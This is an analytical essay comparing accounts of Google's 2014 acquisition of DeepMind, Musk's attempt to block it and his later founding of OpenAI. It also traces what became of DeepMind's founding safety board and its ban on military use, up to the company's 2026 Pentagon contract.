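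Musk's stated reason for trying to stop the sale was safety, and in Isaacson's version he objects only to Page. Mallaby is more suspicious, writing that Musk tried to buy DeepMind "allegedly to safeguard it for humanity", and that if Musk couldn't be the one to build AI, "he wanted nobody to do so". Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for his book, and by then Hassabis had reasons to resent Musk, so Mallaby's version may favour Hassabis about as much as Isaacson's favours Musk.

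Musk's later behaviour gives Mallaby some support. Four people told the Times that in late 2017 Musk planned to take control of OpenAI from its other founders and combine it with Tesla. He left when they resisted. The *Book review* says that Musk used to warn against big corporations controlling AI but has since merged his own AI company into one. Its reviewer wonders whether part of his fear was really about Google.

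Emails that came out in the dispute with OpenAI show that Musk's fear extended to DeepMind itself. In February 2016, he told colleagues at OpenAI that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In December 2018, he wrote that OpenAI had a 0 per cent chance of mattering next to DeepMind and Google without a dramatic change in its work and funding, and that humanity's future was unfortunately "in the hands of Demis". He didn't name Page there. The phrase about one mind has some basis, because Hassabis hoped that a single elite team would develop superintelligence, rather like the Manhattan Project. Musk had a weaker argument for calling Hassabis an evil genius, which was that Hassabis had once worked on a computer game called *Evil Genius*.

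If Musk already thought this way in 2013, keeping DeepMind out of Google wouldn't have reassured him as long as Hassabis ran it, and he would have needed control himself. But he wrote the emails after DeepMind had rejected him and while he was backing a competitor. The *Book review* dates his dislike of Hassabis to 2014, after the failed attempt, and he seems to have admired Hassabis before that. The emails are good evidence that Musk was bitter and afraid of losing, but weaker evidence of what he wanted during the Skype call.

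Musk dropped his first lawsuit against OpenAI in June 2024 and filed a second in federal court two months later. That case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. About a week in, Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head* described Hassabis as one of the trial's most prominent characters, although he was only "hovering around the margins". Because the case concerned OpenAI, its verdict could not settle what Musk had intended for DeepMind. *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified on 12 May against Musk's accusation that he "stole a charity" by turning OpenAI into a business.

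Mallaby is probably right that Musk wanted control, but Musk could also have been sincerely afraid. Someone who believes that AI could end the species, and who trusts almost nobody else to build it, will want to be in charge. Even Altman, who had little cause to flatter Musk, believed that the fear was real. Isaacson quotes him telling the journalist Kara Swisher that Musk was "a jerk", and then adding, "But I think he does really care."

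## Why Google won and what became of the safety conditions

Isaacson covers the sale of DeepMind in one sentence. He dates the announcement to January 2014 but gives no price, rival bidder or reason for Hassabis to prefer Google. Hassabis had been negotiating for most of 2013, and the deal was nearly done by the time Musk called him from the closet in Los Angeles.

### From June to January

Metz and colleagues date the first approaches to the end of 2012, while Mallaby writes that Page offered Hassabis Google's resources in June 2013. Both dates can be right if others at Google made the first approach and Page stepped in some months later. Talks continued that autumn, and Facebook also made an offer. Google and DeepMind had draft papers by early December. Late that month Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, inspected DeepMind's code, and the sale became public in January.

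A buyer inspects code to check that the technology works as the seller described. This usually happens after the two sides have agreed on the main terms, because a seller doesn't want to show its work to a competitor that might still walk away. So when Musk heard about the deal at the end of 2013, Google had probably settled the price and was checking the technology. Musk had perhaps four weeks to find several hundred million dollars. Hassabis could still have backed out, unless he had promised not to talk to other buyers, as sellers often do at that stage.

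### Why Hassabis chose Google

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, offered DeepMind's founders more money than Google did. Fortune, summarising an interview with Hassabis, called this a higher offer, but Metz and colleagues describe a bigger payout to the founders, which doesn't necessarily mean a higher price for the company. The three founders owned about 31 per cent of DeepMind, so they would have received only about 31 cents of each extra dollar on the price. A buyer who mainly wants to win over the founders can spend less by paying them separately, for example with bonuses for staying. Facebook's offer could therefore have been better for Hassabis and worse for investors such as Thiel and Musk.

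The founders had set two conditions for any sale. The buyer could not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board had to oversee its AGI. Zuckerberg wouldn't agree to them, and Hassabis turned him down. Refusing the money is better evidence that the founders cared about safety than anything they said, but it isn't conclusive, because Hassabis had other reasons to like Google. It had enormous computing power, and Page had long been interested in AI. Page's father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, and Page said early in his career that he had built Google solely to found an AI company, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, published in the Economist's magazine 1843 in 2019.

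It is less obvious why Hassabis sold at all, since he had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent. He was tired of raising money, and he doubted that private backers would pay for the years of research he had in mind. Metz and colleagues also point to the Hinton auction, which showed Hassabis how much the big companies would spend on researchers. But Hodson thinks Hassabis didn't need to sell, because DeepMind had plenty of cash and he had sketched a plan to pay for its research by designing games.

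DeepMind may well have had enough money for its needs in 2014, but not for its later growth. In 2017 it spent £200 million on staff alone and lost £282 million, more than half of what Google had paid for the company. Games were unlikely to cover such costs, and Hassabis had already closed one game studio, Elixir, in 2005. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, which draws on Mallaby's book, credits Google's cash with letting DeepMind's scientists do research without worrying much about revenue. OpenAI, by contrast, expected to lose $14 billion in 2026 and was testing advertisements.

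### What a scientist was worth

Google estimated that DeepMind had 30 to 40 key scientists, each worth about $10 million, and so valued the company at $300 million to $400 million. The founders asked for roughly double, or $600 million to $800 million. Metz and colleagues report a price of $650 million and Hodson gives $600 million, both within the founders' range and well above Google's estimate. At $650 million, Google paid between $16 million and $22 million for each key scientist.

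The model treats the purchase as hiring a whole team at once, which makes sense for a company with almost nothing to sell. But $10 million per person was low by Google's standards. Google had recently paid $44 million for Hinton and his two students, or nearly $15 million each. At that rate, 30 to 40 people would have cost $440 million to $587 million. Most of DeepMind's scientists were less eminent than Hinton, but they already worked well together, and Facebook would have been glad to have them.

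In January 2014, the press reported the price as either $400 million or "more than $500 million". The lower figure is the top of the range from Google's model, so it may have come from someone who knew Google's starting position but not the final price. Or someone may have confused pounds with dollars, since British newspapers reported £400 million, then about $660 million.

### Who asked for the safety board

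Page agreed to a safety board, as Isaacson writes, but the terms were Hassabis's. Metz and colleagues and Mallaby both credit DeepMind's founders with demanding the board, and Hodson's reporting supports them. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year leading up to the acquisition, and that senior barristers in London drew it up. The founders had probably been working on it well before Musk knew that DeepMind was for sale. Readers of the Time excerpt could easily conclude that Page was trying to placate Musk, because Isaacson has him agreeing to a "safety council", with Musk as a member, immediately after Musk fails to stop the sale.

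As Hodson describes it, the contract covered DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the company might create it. Google would own DeepMind and pay for its research, but an Ethics Board would control that technology, and Google could not take control of it on its own.

Deciding when a system counts as AGI would be difficult, because researchers still disagree about the definition and Google would have a strong reason to say that DeepMind hadn't got there yet. It is also unclear how independent the board was. Metz and colleagues describe a board of technologists and ethicists, but one of Hodson's sources said that all three founders sat on it. A board that included the founders might protect DeepMind from Google, but would offer the public less protection if DeepMind itself were the risk.

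Hassabis has said that the acquisition agreement barred the use of anything from DeepMind "for military or intelligence purposes". Alex Turner, a research scientist who left the company in June 2026, quoted that line against him the following month in an essay, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, and accused the company of breaking its founding promise.

### The meeting at SpaceX

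The safety board first met on 14 August 2015, more than a year and a half after the sale and about a month after Musk and Page argued in Napa. According to Metz and colleagues, it met in a conference room just outside Musk's office, with a window onto the rocket factory.

Isaacson reports Musk's contempt for the board but not his reasons, though some are easy to guess. Page, Schmidt and Hassabis ran the companies that the board was supposed to oversee, and Google's 19-month wait suggests it was in no hurry to hear from outsiders.

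Hassabis also came to regret the meeting, but for a different reason. In a passage that the *Book review* quotes, Mallaby writes that DeepMind had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith, and that they used what they heard about its plans to "double-cross" Hassabis by starting OpenAI. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who reported to Hassabis, made a similar complaint in The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs OpenAI is beyond any HBO show* (2024). "We opened our labs to all these people, especially Elon," he wrote, and accused them of abusing that openness.

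But Musk had agreed to back a rival before the meeting. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show that on 24 June 2015, seven weeks earlier, he replied "Agree on all" to Altman's plan for an AI lab. So he didn't get the idea from DeepMind's presentation, although it might have helped him judge how far ahead DeepMind was. In one way this makes his conduct look worse than Hassabis thought, because a company director who was planning a competitor would normally have to declare it or stay away, and Musk sat through the meeting. He probably hadn't told Hassabis about the plan, since Hassabis felt so betrayed.

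### From the sale to OpenAI

The June email also casts doubt on other accounts of why OpenAI was founded. Isaacson writes that Musk decided the safety board was worthless and "so" began hosting dinners about AI, went to see President Obama, and then turned to Altman. But Isaacson himself dates the Obama meeting to May 2015, three months before the board met, so Musk's disappointment with the board can't have prompted all of these steps. The dinners may also have started before the board met.

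At the 2026 trial Musk traced OpenAI back to Page, as he had on Fox News, but this time to a single word. In testimony quoted in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he said OpenAI exists because Page called him a speciesist. He then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and answered that it was an open-source non-profit. But Musk had accepted Altman's plan before the Napa party. If Page had already used the word in an earlier conversation, Musk took a fairly long time to act on it.

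The sale of DeepMind explains the founding of OpenAI better than the insult or the board meeting, which probably made Musk more determined. The sale came first, and it gave Google control of a leading AGI company in which Musk no longer had even a small stake. Hassabis seems to agree, since Fortune's interview covers how the sale inspired Musk and Altman to join forces.

OpenAI's founders wanted a safety board of their own. In a November 2015 email published on OpenAI's website, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity. This board would run the whole organisation, so its position would be much stronger than that of a panel set up inside Google's deal. Even so, when OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman in November 2023, it backed down after five days under pressure from investors and employees.

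### Project Mario

Project Mario was the DeepMind founders' years-long effort to win back some of the independence they had sold. According to Axios, Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards taking DeepMind out of Google, and lawyers and bankers worked on the plan for three years. Hoffman was one of the two guests Hassabis had accused of double-crossing him.

Turner describes the negotiations in a longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Hassabis wanted a separate legal structure with a semi-independent board, so that Google's need for profit would not determine what happened to a future AGI. Sundar Pichai, Page's successor as Google's chief executive, refused.

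Google had little reason to agree. It owned all of DeepMind and didn't have to sell, and Hoffman's $1 billion would have covered less than three years of losses at the 2017 rate. The founders' best threat was to leave and take their researchers, since many staff felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google. But a source told Hodson that Alphabet had made the founders wait two more years before they could leave with their full payment from the sale.

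Google was also absorbing parts of DeepMind. In November 2018 it announced that it would take over DeepMind's health division, which handled patient data from British hospitals. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that this data would never be linked to Google's products or services, and he had set up a review panel of outside experts. One of them, Mike Bracken, had already quit because he thought the panel was mostly window-dressing. (Its head disagreed, and DeepMind said that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent.)

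Hassabis eventually gave up on formal safeguards. He told Mallaby that he had once wanted a "trustless" arrangement, one that would work even if people stopped trusting each other, but had decided to try to build real trust instead. He wanted a say when safety questions came up, and he doubted that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis. Events at OpenAI in 2023 give him some support. Turner replies that an executive faces the same pressure as a board, and that shares in the company and friendships with colleagues make it harder to resist. He also points out that Hassabis adopted this view only after Pichai had turned down the alternative.

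### The conditions in 2026

The ban on military use is gone. In 2018 Hassabis, Legg and DeepMind signed a pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Google adopted principles that ruled out AI for weapons and some kinds of surveillance. On 4 February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing that Google had removed those prohibitions. Two months later, Perrigo told him that militaries including those of the United States and Israel were now buying DeepMind's technology, and asked whether he had compromised (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, 2025).

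Hassabis said he didn't think so. He argued that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could assume democratic values would win. Capable AI was also freely available by then, so armies could get it elsewhere. These are serious reasons for changing a policy, but Hassabis also said that "Nothing's changed about our principles", because Google had always weighed benefits against harms. Turner is right that this doesn't fit with removing the prohibitions, since a ban is supposed to hold even when the benefits look large.

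News came out in April 2026 that Google had signed a deal with the Pentagon for classified work, although more than 600 employees had asked Pichai to refuse. Turner writes that the contract's "should not" language on ethical concerns is not binding. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that the US Department of War named Google on 1 May as one of eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks. Turner resigned, and so did the engineer Sofia Liguori, as Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) reported in October. Google still turns down some work, and it stopped bidding for a drone contract. But if the military can use a model for any lawful purpose on a secret network, Google may never find out how the model was used.

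Jeff Dean, who had inspected DeepMind's code before the sale, also signed the 2018 pledge. Turner hoped Dean would threaten to quit over the Pentagon deal. Dean left that August to start a new AI venture, according to Free Press Journal's *With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum*, and there is no public evidence that he left in protest.

The 2014 ban may have been hard to enforce even if its wording was strong. Google owned DeepMind, and a company is unlikely to sue its owner. The founders might have been able to sue, but they worked for Google. The ban also became a much greater burden on Google in 2023, when it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, because a rule about one London company's research would now cover Gemini, Google's most important AI model.

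The safety board has left even less trace. Isaacson writes that its first meeting was also its last. Hodson in 2019 described the Ethics Board as if it still existed, so the founders may have kept it going without Musk and the other guests. DeepMind refused to answer his detailed questions about the agreement. As of 2026, there is no public sign of an outside board with power over Google's AGI. Hassabis moved to chairman in August 2026, which Nolan linked to delayed models and a string of departures, but he still has influence at Google.
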